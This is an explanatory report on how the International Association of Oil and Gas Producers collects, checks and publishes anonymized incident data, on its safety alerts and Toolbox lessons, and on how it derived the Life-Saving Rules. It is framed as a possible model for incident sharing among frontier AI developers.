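# Voluntary safety data sharing in the oil and gas industry, and whether frontier AI developers could copy it

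## How the association collects and publishes incident data

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) is a trade association for the upstream industry, which finds and extracts oil and gas onshore and offshore. Since 1985 it has collected figures from its member companies on deaths, injuries and other incidents at work, and it publishes them with each company's results anonymized. IOGP does not require members to report, but most of those that operate oil and gas fields do. The scheme is a possible model for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like oil and gas companies, they could learn from one another's incidents but have commercial and legal reasons to keep them quiet.

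### The association and its members

IOGP began in London in August 1974, according to *International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP)*, its entry in UIA's Yearbook of International Organizations. It was first called the E&P Forum, short for exploration and production, and took its present name in 1999. The founders wanted better communication between the upstream industry and an increasingly complex set of international regulators, according to the directory of organisations kept by SeaDataNet, a European marine data network.

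IOGP first focused on weather forecasting and offshore structures rather than safety. Graham Henley, its chief executive, told Energy Voice around its fiftieth anniversary that the earliest committees worked on these problems because companies were moving into the northern North Sea and faced the same harsh conditions there. Energy Voice also cites a 1975 British Medical Association report that put North Sea oil workers' risk of death at ten times that of coal miners. IOGP began counting incidents systematically a decade after that report.

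IOGP has over 90 members, including integrated energy companies, national oil companies, independent producers, service companies and other industry associations. In June 2021, IOGP's *Our Members* listed Shell, Petrobras, Saudi Aramco and Woodside. The members that are operating companies supply the accident data. When an oil company hires a drilling contractor, the oil company reports the contractor's hours and injuries to IOGP.

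IOGP says its members meet over 40% of the world's oil and gas demand. An older claim, in the SeaDataNet entry, was that they supplied more than half the world's oil and about a third of its gas. The two claims are hard to compare directly because the first combines oil and gas. Both cover all members, including companies that send no data.

IOGP also lobbies international regulators and, through its European office, the European Union on the industry's behalf. It therefore defends the industry's interests while holding the largest collection of upstream accident records, and outsiders should keep that in mind when reading the results.

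"The submission of data is voluntary and is not mandated by IOGP Membership," according to IOGP (2026), the notice for the report on 2025 data. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2020) had the same wording nearly six years earlier. A company can join, pay its fees and read what the others have contributed without submitting any data.

### One year's data, from guide to report

IOGP starts each year's data cycle early in the following year by issuing a user guide. For the 2025 data, it published the *Safety data reporting user guide* (2026) on 5 February 2026 and the main report on 18 June. This gave companies and IOGP staff about four and a half months to fill in the forms, check them and write the report.

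IOGP's *Safety data reporting user guide* (2020), the edition for 2019 data, consists mostly of definitions. The basic ones rank injuries by severity, starting with death. Next is the lost work day case, in which an injured person is unfit for any work on any day after the accident, including weekends and leave. Someone who sprains an ankle on Friday, could not have worked on Saturday and is back on Monday counts as a lost work day case even if they missed no shifts. Below that are the restricted work day case, in which the person can work but cannot do their full normal job, and the medical treatment case, in which the injury needs more than first aid. Companies do not report injuries that need only first aid.

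Under the same guide, an injury is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an older injury. The ordinary commute is excluded unless the worker uses transport that the company requires. The association counts a death in the year of the accident, even if the victim dies the following January.

Contractors worked roughly 70% of the hours in 2020, an estimate based on the deaths and death rates in IOGP (2021). IOGP sorts their contracts into three modes. In Mode 1, the contractor works under the oil company's safety management system. In Mode 2, the contractor runs its own system, which has to fit with the client's, and reports its accidents to the client. The oil company's submission covers contractors and subcontractors in both modes. Mode 3 covers suppliers whose work needs no such link, such as hotels, airlines, taxi firms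 and factories that make parts for many customers. The submission leaves out their accidents, as well as those at a contractor's construction site that other customers share. Excluding these suppliers is reasonable, since an oil company can hardly count an airline's hours, but it means that whether the death of a worker building part of a platform appears in the data depends on the yard and the contract.

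Companies also use the forms to report deaths among members of the public. IOGP reviews these deaths for lessons, but its published rates cover only company and contractor workers.

Oil companies routinely share ownership of a field, so without a rule for joint ventures, one death could appear in several companies' submissions or in none. A member therefore reports data only for operations that it runs, or where it has a majority or controlling interest and one of its officers is the venture's senior managing director. If company A runs a field and owns 40% of it, while B and C own the rest, only A reports the field's hours and injuries.

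If the partners have set up a separate joint venture company, that company reports its own data if it is an IOGP member. Otherwise, the IOGP members among its owners have to agree on which of them takes the lead on reporting. Two members who operate a field jointly have to make the same agreement. IOGP leaves these arrangements to the companies, so a field could be counted twice or not at all if the partners don't talk to each other.

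The company fills in a set of forms for each country where it operates. Report 1 covers injury counts, and two annexes break down the lost work day cases by cause and by activity. Each fatal incident needs its own Report 2, with a short description and a set of standard codes. Report 3 covers high potential events, meaning incidents or near misses that could realistically have killed someone in other circumstances. The remaining forms cover motor vehicle crashes, process safety events (unplanned releases of oil, gas or another hazardous material) and well control incidents. A single accident can need several forms. If leaking gas explodes and kills a worker, the company counts the death on Report 1, describes it on Report 2, and enters the leak on Reports 5 and 5B, along with the safety barriers that failed.

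The scheme is voluntary, but participating companies must complete one form, a self-assessment of how closely their figures match what IOGP asked for. A company that records injuries by a national regulator's definition rather than IOGP's, for example, can say so there. IOGP's staff use the answers when they check the figures.

Company staff enter the data directly into IOGP's safety database, which has automatic checks built in. According to IOGP, two groups then validate each submission. The first is the secretariat, IOGP's own staff, who deal with the companies and so know who sent what. The second is a committee or similar body of specialists in that type of data. IOGP draws its experts from member organisations, so these specialists could be reviewing a rival's accident record. To prevent them from identifying the company, IOGP uses blind coding, which replaces the company's name with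 a code before they see the data. If they doubt a figure, they cannot contact the company directly, so the secretariat asks on their behalf.

Every year since 2014, a group of process safety engineers and reporting experts has carried out an additional review of the process safety events that companies submit, according to *Analysis of Process Safety Data Aims To Keep People Alive*, an article in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Over several years, the group has also developed a standard list of the points where releases occur and a set of key words for their causes.

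If a figure looks wrong and the company cannot confirm it, the secretariat may drop it from the data set. A strange figure that the company does confirm presumably stays in. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal or a misread definition, but they are much less likely to catch an injury that nobody wrote down. IOGP and its members state that they do not guarantee the accuracy of the published figures.

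### What readers can see

IOGP's annual report lists every company that sent data. It breaks the results down by region, by function (exploration, drilling, production, construction) and by company, with codes in place of company names. Each company knows its own code, so it can compare its results with the others without learning which company each result belongs to.

IOGP keeps each company's results anonymous but names the contributors, so a reader can also work out which companies did not take part. Saudi Aramco, for instance, was on the membership list of June 2021 but is not among the contributors that IOGP lists for 2018, 2019 or 2020.

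Anyone can download the report from IOGP for free; the one for 2025 data has 153 pages. Anyone can also search IOGP's database of fatal incidents. Each record gives the region, the country, whether the accident happened onshore or offshore, its cause and the activity under way. It also gives each victim's job and age, and whether they worked for the oil company or a contractor. IOGP offers a similar database of high potential events. Members get a little more than the public, because they can log in and download the causal data and the figures behind the charts in editable form.

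IOGP removes the names of people and companies before it publishes, but its fatality records are detailed enough that a reader who already knows of an accident from the news could often identify it. Four of the workers who died in 2024 were killed in a drone strike in the Kurdistan region of Iraq (JPT, 2025), and very few companies can have lost four people that way. Anonymity probably protects a company's injury rate well, because no outsider could reconstruct it, but gives little protection for its worst accidents, which tend to become public anyway.

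Publication is also slow. An accident in January 2025 appeared in a June 2026 report, about seventeen months later. IOGP relied for years on safety alerts to give quicker warning. These were short notices about single incidents, sent separately from the annual data.

### From counts to rates

To compare years with different amounts of work, IOGP divides the number of deaths by an exposure measure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. For injuries, that measure is hours worked, excluding holidays and leave. Onshore, companies report actual hours including overtime, generally about 2,000 a year for each person. Offshore, they calculate hours from a 12-hour working day, which gives between 1,600 and 2,300 a year depending on the shift pattern.

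The fatal accident rate (FAR) is the number of company and contractor workers who die per 100 million hours worked. In 2024, in the IOGP figures that JPT reported, 32 workers died in 4,159 million hours:

FAR = (32 ÷ 4,159 million) × 100 million = 0.77

Assuming 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, those hours equal the work of about 2.1 million people, and the fatality rate equals one death a year for every 65,000 workers.

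Three other rates follow the same pattern.

| Rate | What IOGP counts | Per | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident rate (FAR) | Deaths | 100 million hours | 0.77 |
| Fatal incident rate (FIR) | Incidents that killed at least one worker | 100 million hours | 0.50 |
| Total recordable injury rate (TRIR) | Deaths, lost work day cases, restricted work day cases and medical treatment cases | 1 million hours | 0.81 |
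| Lost time injury rate (LTIR) | Deaths and lost work day cases | 1 million hours | 0.24 |

The FIR here is calculated from that year's 21 fatal incidents, and the other values come from JPT. The FAR of 0.77 and the TRIR of 0.81 are close only because they use different units. Recordable injuries are about a hundred times as common as deaths.

The FIR can never be higher than the FAR, and the gap between them roughly indicates how many people die in each fatal accident. In 2024 the average was about one and a half. Explosions, fires and burns raised the average, with 13 deaths in five incidents. A single helicopter crash can give a company or region a high FAR, and the FIR distinguishes that from a series of separate accidents.

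Some companies do not report medical treatment cases for every country. Where those cases are missing, IOGP also excludes the company's deaths and other injuries in that country from the TRIR. Otherwise a company could look safer by recording less. The FAR uses all the hours in the database.

The denominator has a large effect on the FAR. Five more workers died in 2024 than in 2023, yet the FAR fell by 6%, from 0.82, because reported hours rose by 26%. That increase could have come from more work or from more companies sending data, and the FAR would be the same either way. The rate also depends on which deaths are included. IOGP counts the four people killed in the drone strike as workplace deaths, and without them the FAR for 2024 would have been 0.67.

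Deaths are also few enough that chance can change the rates considerably. Three oil company employees died in 2019 and four in 2020, and that one extra death, combined with a fall in hours worked, raised the company FAR by 22%. In the same year, the contractor FAR fell by 41%. IOGP publishes five-year rolling averages for regions and functions beside the annual values, and the averages are the better figures for anything smaller than the whole industry.

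Process safety events have their own denominator, which is hours worked in drilling and production. IOGP divides the number of Tier 1 events (the most serious) and Tier 2 events (the next most serious) by those hours (IOGP, 2025, for the 2024 data). Hours suit leaks less well than injuries, because how often a plant leaks surely depends more on the amount and age of its equipment than on how many people work beside it. But companies already count hours and can agree on what an hour is. For vehicle crashes, the denominator is kilometres driven.

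High potential events have no rate, and a rate would not be meaningful. In its user guide, IOGP asks companies to send the events with the most useful information for others, so the number on file reflects what companies chose to send. A higher number in one year may mean that the year was more dangerous or that companies were more willing to share.

### How the collection grew

IOGP began collecting injury data in 1985. It says it added descriptions of fatal incidents in 1991 and of high potential events in 2000. This order makes sense because a death is hard to hide and easy to define, whereas a near miss gets reported only if somebody notices it, judges how bad it could have been, and volunteers the information.

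In 2010 IOGP added a standard list of causal factors, from which the company picks the causes of each fatal incident or high potential event. Half the list covers what people did or failed to do, such as standing in the line of fire, using a tool wrongly or working while tired, and the other half covers conditions such as defective guards, poor maintenance and inadequate supervision. The codes make it possible to add up causes across hundreds of accidents in dozens of countries. However, the company that had the accident chooses the codes, so it must decide for itself whether to cite "Poor leadership/organisational culture". Companies also mark which of the nine Life-Saving Rules applied. These are short rules for dangerous tasks that IOGP drew from its records of fatal incidents.

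In the same year, IOGP piloted the collection of data on process safety events, according to JPT. It used criteria consistent with those of the American Petroleum Institute, which refineries and chemical plants use. An event is Tier 1 if, for example, it kills a worker or injures one badly enough to miss work, sends a member of the public to hospital, leads officials to evacuate a community, causes more than $100,000 of direct damage by fire or explosion, or releases more than a set quantity of material within an hour. The last criterion matters most for learning because it captures large leaks that hurt nobody. Companies report sabotage on a separate form because the remedy is thought to be mostly security.

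IOGP has also changed its categories. Aviation accidents became a separate cause in 2016, after years under "other". Dropped objects became a separate cause in 2018; until then, some of those accidents were in the category for workers caught in, under or between things. Excavation became a separate activity in 2019. These changes make the new data more useful but slightly harder to compare with earlier years. In comparisons of causes before and after the 2018 change, a fall in one category may reflect accidents moving to another.

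The latest addition is permanent impairments, which are life-changing but non-fatal injuries. The older figures list them as lost work day cases, along with injuries as minor as a sprained ankle. An expert group agreed on a common definition in 2022, and IOGP published the first results, for 2022 and 2023, in March 2025 in *Safety performance indicators* (2025). For 2024, IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* on fatalities and permanent impairments covers 3.4 billion hours of work from 51 companies. The main data set for that year covers almost 4.2 billion, so about a fifth of those hours are still missing from the permanent impairment data.

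## How safety alerts were shared, and whether they were read

Safety alerts let IOGP send out the lesson from a single incident as soon as a company was ready to share it, without waiting for the annual report.

### From a Word form to a mailing list

Oil and gas companies, regulators and suppliers could all submit alerts to IOGP. The sender filled in a Word form with as much detail as possible and emailed it with any pictures. IOGP put the alert in a database on its Safety Zone website and emailed it to registered users. IOGP said its members had set up the site for their own staff, their contractors and other organisations.

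Sharing alerts was much looser than the annual data collection, which had definitions and codes. An alert only had to describe one event well enough for someone else to avoid a similar one.

Other associations passed the alerts on. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) relayed IOGP's Safety Alert 284, about a small steam leak from a pressure gauge, and another about an engineer who died at work. A small steam leak would barely show in the annual figures unless it hurt someone, so the alerts could cover events that the statistics miss. But IMCA also relays notices from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Marine Safety Forum and the Royal New Zealand Navy, and its archive has more than 2,200 posts. A contractor on two or three such mailing lists could easily receive more alerts than anyone had time to read.

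### One lesson in detail

IOGP also sends out lessons from well control incidents, in which a crew loses or nearly loses control of the pressure in a well. Like the alerts, each lesson describes one event and what to do differently. IOGP issued one on 23 February 2021 about equipment that shot out of a well. The International Well Control Forum (IWCF), which sets syllabuses for training drilling crews, summarised it in *IOGP Well Control Incident Lesson Sharing*.

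The crew was doing a workover, which is maintenance on an existing well. They had filled the well with fluid heavy enough to hold back the oil and gas below. They then installed a fitting called a tubing hanger so they could test the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well that can seal it in an emergency. When they began to release the hanger after the test, it flew out of the well along with the length of pipe they were using to handle it. The crew closed the preventer and let the pressure off through a side line.

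The only cause the lesson gives is that nobody had shown that there was no pressure under the hanger before the crew released it. It recommends reinforcing the use of procedures, including having the site supervisor check that the equipment is lined up correctly and that the crew is following the procedure.

A driller can use the first of these directly, by proving there is no pressure before releasing a hanger. The recommendation is weaker, because "reinforce the procedures" would fit almost any accident, and IWCF's summary does not explain why the crew missed the check. Even so, the summary is far more useful to someone about to do the same job than a count of the year's well control incidents.

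Some lessons are more specific, such as one from March 2024 about a kick (an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into the well) that happened while a rig was disconnecting ahead of a hurricane. Its recommendations, reposted by Napier-Sewell (2024), include setting alarms for a change of 0.2 pounds per gallon in the weight of the drilling fluid.

It is hard to tell how soon after an incident IOGP issues these lessons, because its lists give the month of issue but not the date of the incident. The early lessons covered old incidents as well as recent ones, according to OGP's *Offshore safety* (2013), a bulletin from when IOGP was called OGP.

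### Why workers seldom read alerts

According to *A Toolbox to help frontline personnel learn from incidents* (King, 2020), companies typically emailed alerts to staff or pinned them to noticeboards. Staff seldom read them because companies sent too many and didn't target them at the people whose work they concerned. Stuart King is a technical manager at the Energy Institute, a London-based professional body for the energy industry, and drew partly on research the institute had funded.

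The alerts were often badly written too. Office staff compiled them from investigation reports, with little or no input from the people involved in the accident, and gave readers too much detail, too little, or the wrong kind. King says, more mildly, that the content of alerts shared through IOGP and other trade organisations is "not always optimal for learning". Companies often made better material, such as videos, for their own staff, but seldom shared it.

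Timing also mattered. A worker who reads about a lifting accident months before the next lift may see no use in the alert, or may have forgotten it by then. In the research that King cites, learning from an incident takes several steps. The company reports the incident, investigates it and tells the workforce. The workers then need time to think about how the same thing could happen in their own job and to change how they do it, but many companies stopped once they had sent the alert.

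King doesn't say how many people opened an alert, and most of his criticism concerns companies' internal alerts rather than IOGP's emails. He was also arguing for a replacement that his own institute had built. But seven major energy companies had commissioned that replacement, so they probably thought their existing alerts weren't working well.

### Toolbox and the lawyers

The replacement, Toolbox, is a free website that works like a phone app. The Energy Institute built it for supervisors who want a lesson to go through with their crew before the day's work. They can search by task or hazard, in categories close to IOGP's Life-Saving Rules, and save lessons to use offline. Toolbox has no login, because logins had put people off the companies' earlier apps and kept many contractors out. But without logins, the institute cannot tell which companies' workers use it.

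A written lesson is typically about 350 words and has four parts: what happened, why it happened, what "they" learned, and questions for the reader or crew. One suggested question is "How can something like this happen here?" The institute added questions to all the lessons because very little of the material companies sent had any.

The seven companies expected to gain from pooling their lessons because many of them use the same contractors, but they first had to overcome legal objections to sharing the material. The institute edits every item to make it anonymous, which King calls "a key means of overcoming any legal objections to its publication". *Putting safety in the hands of workers*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funded Toolbox, also mentions legal obstacles to telling competitors about things that have gone wrong.

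Neither source explains what the lawyers were afraid of. Presumably they feared that a company's own written account of why someone got hurt could help a person suing the company or a regulator prosecuting it. Removing the company's name makes the account harder to find and use this way, but it doesn't protect the investigation report in the company's files.

Anonymity also makes the lesson less useful to an engineer, who has nobody to ask which model of valve failed or whether the fix worked. That probably matters less to a supervisor with ten minutes to fill before a shift, and Toolbox is mainly for supervisors. King doesn't report how many incidents the companies' lawyers still held back.

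### What the 2019 pilot measured

The seven companies tried out Toolbox from May to July 2019, with about 50 written lessons and 10 videos, all in English. Over two months, 1,880 people in 46 countries used it 3,605 times. Only 30% of them came back after their first visit. The UK and the US accounted for 60% of the use.

King also collected 110 replies to an online survey, equal to about 6% of Toolbox's users. About 95% of respondents agreed that Toolbox would help prevent incidents, and nearly 90% that it would improve how they worked. These are the opinions of a small group who chose to answer. Three-quarters of them said they were testing the site, and testing made up half of all use. Only about a quarter of use was in safety briefings and similar meetings, the main setting the institute had in mind.

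The less favourable answers are probably more informative. About 30% of respondents felt their job gave them few opportunities to use Toolbox. About 60% wanted their company to connect it to systems such as the permit to work, the document that authorises a hazardous job. A supervisor filling in a permit for work at height could then see a relevant lesson without searching for it.

King reports that none of the companies in the pilot had formally introduced Toolbox at its sites, and that each tested it in its own way. At the few locations where he could make a crude estimate, between 10% and 22% of the intended users had opened it. The share who saw its lessons could be higher, because a supervisor who showed a lesson to a whole crew counted as one user.

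Nobody measured accidents. King says that measuring Toolbox's effect on them would probably require comparing similar sites with and without it for a year or longer. He writes that, within its limitations, the pilot can be said to have proven all four of its hypotheses, including that Toolbox enables people to work more safely. He concedes that the evidence for that hypothesis is not conclusive, but calls it "strong". It isn't strong, because it consists of users' predictions about a website that most of them were only trying out.

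Toolbox gained users after its launch in September 2019. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation article, which is undated but mentions COVID-19, King puts the total at nearly 40,000 users in 180 countries. By then the site had more than 300 accounts of accidents. Even if all the users worked upstream, they would equal only about 2% of the 2.1 million full-time workers implied by the work hours reported to IOGP for 2024. The comparison is rough, because Toolbox also has users in shipping and other industries, and crews share a screen. The total also includes everyone who visited only once.

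### IOGP hands over its alerts

IOGP announced a partnership with the Energy Institute in August 2023 (KeyFacts Energy, *IOGP Partnership with EI will further improve learning*, 30 August 2023). Steve Norton, then IOGP's safety director, said in IOGP's *Partnership with the Energy Institute will further improve learning* that IOGP could have spent years and a lot of money on its own mobile tool, but working with the institute was quicker, cheaper and more effective.

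IOGP did not stop sharing its own alerts straight away. It was still inviting submissions on 20 April 2024, but by 21 January 2025 it had posted a notice that it was "no longer circulating and sharing safety alerts". It probably stopped between those dates. It may have stopped earlier, because IOGP does not always update its web pages. In *Learning from events*, it was still inviting new alerts for its database in March 2026.

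At first, IOGP promised to forward any alerts it received to Toolbox. It now asks member companies to send alerts there directly, according to IOGP's *Safety Zone*. This request is narrower than the old one, which also included regulators and suppliers. IOGP has taken the Safety Zone website offline, but the old alerts are on Toolbox.

If King is right about why alerts went unread, IOGP lost little by closing another mailing list. Supervisors are more likely to use a site where they can search for the job they are supervising. The change adds some work for companies, because a member that already sends IOGP its annual data now has to deal with a second organisation to share a lesson quickly. Sharing is still voluntary, so even a small inconvenience could reduce the number of alerts.

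### Why the well control lessons continued

IOGP kept the well control lessons, which date back to the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from a well, killed 11 crew on that rig in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a major oil spill. In July, IOGP set up the Global Industry Response Group, with more than 100 specialists and managers from some 20 companies, according to IOGP's *Well control*. The group was to learn from the blowout and similar accidents, such as the one at Montara off Australia.

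The group called for an industry-wide database of well control incidents. In May 2011 IOGP formed the Wells Expert Committee, whose job includes analysing incident reports and sharing the lessons. IOGP's *15 Years of the Wells Expert Committee* still describes this as one of the committee's core functions.

By January 2013 the committee was sharing lessons, and OGP claimed that one of them had "already helped to avert a new well control incident". It did not identify the well, the company or the lesson, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Some years later the committee had issued over 50 alerts and two reports on the patterns in them, according to Taco Franssen, who chaired IOGP's Safety Committee, in *Safety*. He listed human factors and risk management among the main causes, and said the blowout preventer had worked as designed in every reported incident where the crew needed it. That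 is reassuring if companies report everything, but a failed preventer is the kind of incident a company would least want to report.

Franssen gives a more concrete example of improvement, from a separate database of blowout preventer faults that IOGP runs with the International Association of Drilling Contractors. The database showed a run of leaks in small pipes and couplings, mainly because people had not followed the manufacturer's instructions when connecting them. Once the companies corrected this, leak problems fell by more than 80%, though he doesn't give the number of leaks before or after. The companies had pooled enough similar faults to find a common cause, which they could not have found from an alert about a single leak.

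The well control lessons also avoid some of the problems that King found with alerts. IOGP issued one a month from October 2023 to July 2024, few enough for subscribers to read. Subscribers probably work with wells, so most lessons will be relevant to their jobs. IWCF matches lessons to the parts of its syllabus that they illustrate, and IOGP has turned some into videos for discussion. One 12-minute video covers a sudden release of gas while a crew was permanently closing a well. A worker suffered a painful injury during the evacuation.

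Well control incidents have also led to written guidance, though slowly. Several happened because companies were overconfident in their forecasts of pore pressure (the pressure of fluids in the rock) and crews missed the early signs that it was higher than expected. Incident data on this problem was gathered in 2017, according to Australia's offshore safety regulator (NOPSEMA, 2023). Regulators then found a gap in the international guidance, and IOGP published its own guidance in 2022.

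In October 2023 IOGP issued another lesson about uncertain pore pressure. Managed pressure drilling, which uses automated equipment to control the pressure in a well, comes up in lessons from 2016, 2021, 2023 and 2024. This may only mean that more companies now use the technique. Writing more generally about process safety in *Monthly Reflections April 2026*, Tom Frost, IOGP's director for health, safety, security and wells, said that it pained him to see "so many recurring incidents that could have been avoided". In Norwegian waters, the potential for major accidents has fallen steadily since 2005, but the contribution from well control incidents has stayed about the same, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority's *Causal factors and measures for well control incidents* (2023).

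## The case for voluntary and anonymous sharing

Many of the accidents in IOGP's records are familiar to the industry as a whole but rare at any single company. IOGP's main argument for pooling the records is that one company has too few deaths to learn from.

### Too few deaths at one company

Chris Hawkes, then IOGP's safety director, argued to an Australian industry audience that a large shared database allows analysis "on a scale that is not possible for any individual member company" (*Eliminating fatalities from the upstream oil and gas industry*, 2019). He was referring especially to deaths and major process safety events.

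The 2024 figures show how large the difference is. Members reported 21 fatal incidents in 4,159 million hours of work, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). Take a company with 50 million hours a year, or about 25,000 full-time workers, whose work is as dangerous as the average. The number of fatal incidents it should expect in a year is:

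(21 ÷ 4,159 million) × 50 million = 0.25

That is one fatal incident every four years or so. If the incidents happen independently of each other, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of a year with none:

e^(−0.25) = 0.78

So the company has a 78% chance of having no fatal incident to investigate, while the pool has 21. The chance that it has two or more to compare is under 3%. Particular kinds of accident are rarer still. Five of the 21 incidents were explosions, fires or burns, so the company would have one about every 17 years.

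The company also learns little about its safety from a year without deaths. Even if its work were twice as dangerous as the average, it would have a 60% chance of a year without a fatal incident.

The company would have about 40 smaller, recordable injuries a year to study instead, but these are a poor guide to deaths. JPT's *Industry Safety Data*, a summary of a paper on IOGP's figures, reports that the industry's injury rates fell between 2014 and 2016 while its fatal accident rate rose. Frost (2026) reports in *Monthly Reflections June 2026* that this happened again in 2025, when the recordable injury rate fell by 6% and the fatal accident rate rose by 75%. A company watching only its own injury rate could easily have thought it was getting safer.

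This argument comes mostly from IOGP's own staff, but anyone can check the arithmetic. However, it is an equally good argument for a compulsory pool run by a regulator that names the companies. Hawkes also wrote that none of the fatal incidents in the five years up to 2015 were "new". If the industry already recognises most of the causes, another year of records will reveal few unknown dangers. The records are more useful for showing which known dangers kill the most people, which is mainly how IOGP has used them.

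### Whether anonymity makes companies more candid

In its user guide, IOGP calls open sharing "essential for learning", but it doesn't show there that companies report more because of the anonymity.

The reason is probably that, as with Toolbox's lessons, an account that does not name the company is harder to use against it in court, and a competitor cannot easily use the account to win a contract.

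Olav Skår, who followed Hawkes as safety director, put the general case against blame in a set of slides. "Blame fixes nothing" is one of the principles listed by Skår (2022), in *HFC presentation*. He also treats trust as a decision that depends on three quantities: the share of cases that deserve trust (A), the value gained when trust is well placed (Vg) and the value lost when it is misplaced (Vl). Presumably trust is worthwhile when:

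A × Vg > (1 − A) × Vl

The same calculation applies to a company deciding whether to tell its competitors about an accident. Suppose it would lose nine times as much from misplaced trust as it would gain from well-placed trust. It should then share only if it thinks the chance of good treatment is above 90%. If anonymity reduces the possible loss until it equals the gain, the chance only has to be above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how anonymity could increase reporting without making anyone more trustworthy.

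The evidence that blame gets in the way of learning is stronger within companies than between them. One IOGP member company re-examined 353 incidents that it had flagged as possible rule-breaking by workers and found wider causes, such as unclear procedures or a lack of resources, in 90% of them (IOGP, 2018). Simply disciplining the workers would have missed those causes. But this finding may not apply to sharing between companies, where the fear is of being taken to court rather than of being disciplined by a boss. Anonymity there would also shield the company, which is usually the one able to fix problems such as unclear procedures.

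Some of the anonymous accounts are frank. HSE Review (2025) summarises several from North America. In one, a hoisting block struck and killed a worker on a rig, and the causes cited included disabled or missing guards, warning systems or safety devices. In another, three contractors died in a fire off Mexico that spread because of hazardous chemicals stored on two levels of the platform. Few companies would put such details in a press release, but nobody has shown that the companies involved would have left them out of a report with their names on it.

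Other companies give too little detail even when they are anonymous. When IOGP reviewed 412 fatal incidents from 2008 to 2017, it had to set aside 38 because the companies had given too little information. The problem was worse for process safety. Going by the figures in IOGP's *Process Safety Fundamentals*, 13 of 81 fatal events between 2007 and 2023, or about one in six, lacked enough detail to assess.

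The case for keeping reports voluntary is strongest for near misses. Industry associations and the US offshore regulator typically receive reports only of incidents that companies must report by law, according to JPT's *Risk management*, so a pattern in other events could go unnoticed until a major accident. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes a proposed voluntary scheme meant for learning, not for measuring any company's performance. A regulator can order companies to report near misses, but it can hardly check whether they reported one that caused no injury or damage. If a high count made a company look bad, its staff would have a good reason to stop recording near misses.

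### The same definitions in some 90 countries

The data covered operations in 104 countries in 2017, according to Hawkes, and 92 in 2023, according to IOGP (2026). No regulator has authority over more than a small part of those operations. Norway's regulator cannot order a company to report an accident in Angola, but IOGP can ask companies to report accidents in both countries on the same forms, with the same definition of a lost work day case.

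In June 2018 the International Regulators' Forum, whose members come from ten countries including the US, the UK, Norway and Brazil, called for "a substantial increase in the sharing of data across industry". It wanted boards and chief executives to make sharing a priority, and suggested borrowing from industries such as transport. IOGP quotes the appeal in its user guide. The regulators' support matters because they have no obvious interest in flattering IOGP, but the quoted passage doesn't mention anonymity.

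The ten regulators could also agree on common definitions themselves, but they would still have no power over the other 80 or so countries. IOGP has no power there either, and its common definitions help only where a member chooses to send data.

### How fatal incidents became nine rules

IOGP's best-known product from the pool is the Life-Saving Rules, the first set of which it dates to 2010. A task force studied 1,484 fatal incidents from 1991 to 2010 and 1,173 high potential events from 2000 to 2010, looking for the activities most likely to kill someone and for simple actions within the worker's own control. This work led to 18 rules, which IOGP said could have prevented around 70% of the deaths.

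Many companies already had their own rules, so a contractor who moved between clients had to learn several versions for the same job. In 2017 IOGP set out to produce a shorter set that more companies would accept. Carvalho, Walker and colleagues (2020) describe the revision in *Data driven update to industry Life-Saving Rules*. They came from IOGP, BP, Husky Energy and the service company Schlumberger, and several had worked on the rules.

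The revision team started with 710 deaths from 2008 to 2017. It set aside deaths from process safety events, air transport and violence, because the rules deal with what an individual can control. That left 450 deaths. The team dropped another 45 for lack of information and compared the remaining 405 with the nine proposed rules, which covered 330 of them, or 81%.

| Rule | What it asks of the worker | Deaths covered, 2008–2017 |
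|---|---|---|
| Line of fire | Stay clear of moving objects, vehicles, pressure releases and falling objects | 135 |
| Driving | Wear a seatbelt, keep to the speed limit and leave the phone alone | 45 |
| Safe mechanical lifting | Keep people out of the lifting area and never walk under a load | 38 |
| Working at height | Tie on to an approved anchor point | 33 |
| Energy isolation | Check that power and pressure are off, and test for any that remains | 26 |
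| Confined space | Confirm that the air is safe and get authorisation before entering | 21 |
| Bypassing safety controls | Get authorisation before disabling safety equipment | 16 |
| Work authorisation | Have a valid permit, and stop if conditions change | 10 |
| Hot work | Remove flammable material and check for gas before creating sparks or flames | 6 |

IOGP later found that the rules also applied to 46 of the process safety deaths, which brought the total to 376, or 53% of all 710 deaths. That percentage is a better guide than 81% to how much the rules could achieve.

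The team dropped some of the old rules, such as those on drugs and alcohol, because other policies already covered them. It dropped the excavation rule because trench collapses and similar accidents caused only 2% of deaths. A single company could hardly have judged that from its own records.

Each rule is a set of first-person promises, such as "I never walk under a suspended load". IOGP expects companies to make it possible to keep these promises by fitting seatbelts and anchor points and by letting anyone stop a job. It also asks them to adopt all nine rules word for word and add none, so that contractors find the same rules at every site.

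The figure of 376 comes from IOGP's own analysis. The team chose rules to fit a set of deaths and then counted how many of those same deaths the rules fitted, so the total was bound to be high. The count also assumes that each worker could have followed the rule in time. The choice of topics still seems sound, since Frost reports that most fatal incidents since 2018 have also involved a broken rule.

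An IOGP article published during the pandemic quotes Skår as saying, "The Rules do save lives. We have the evidence." The article supports this with an estimate that the rules could have saved about 400 people in ten years. The estimate counts people who died, so it does not show that the rules saved anyone.

### The Process Safety Fundamentals

The Life-Saving Rules are less suited to leaks and explosions, which may begin with a change to the plant made by someone other than the people near the fire. In 2020 IOGP published ten Process Safety Fundamentals for these events. The idea came from a member company that gave its own set to the industry, according to an IOGP article in Energy Voice. IOGP compared the company's set with the pooled data and adapted it. The data covered 56 fatal process safety events from 2007 to 2017, which killed 128 people, according to IOGP's *Process safety*.

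The fundamentals are shared principles for workers, supervisors and managers. IOGP's *Process Safety Fundamentals* (2020), a card for the launch, lists them:

- respect hazards
- apply procedures
- sustain barriers
- stay within operating limits
- maintain safe isolation
- walk the line (check the route that the oil or gas will take through the pipes and valves)
- control ignition sources
- recognise change
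- stop if the unexpected occurs
- watch for weak signals

In practice, a crew should discuss the process safety hazards before it starts a task and raise any that the risk assessment has missed.

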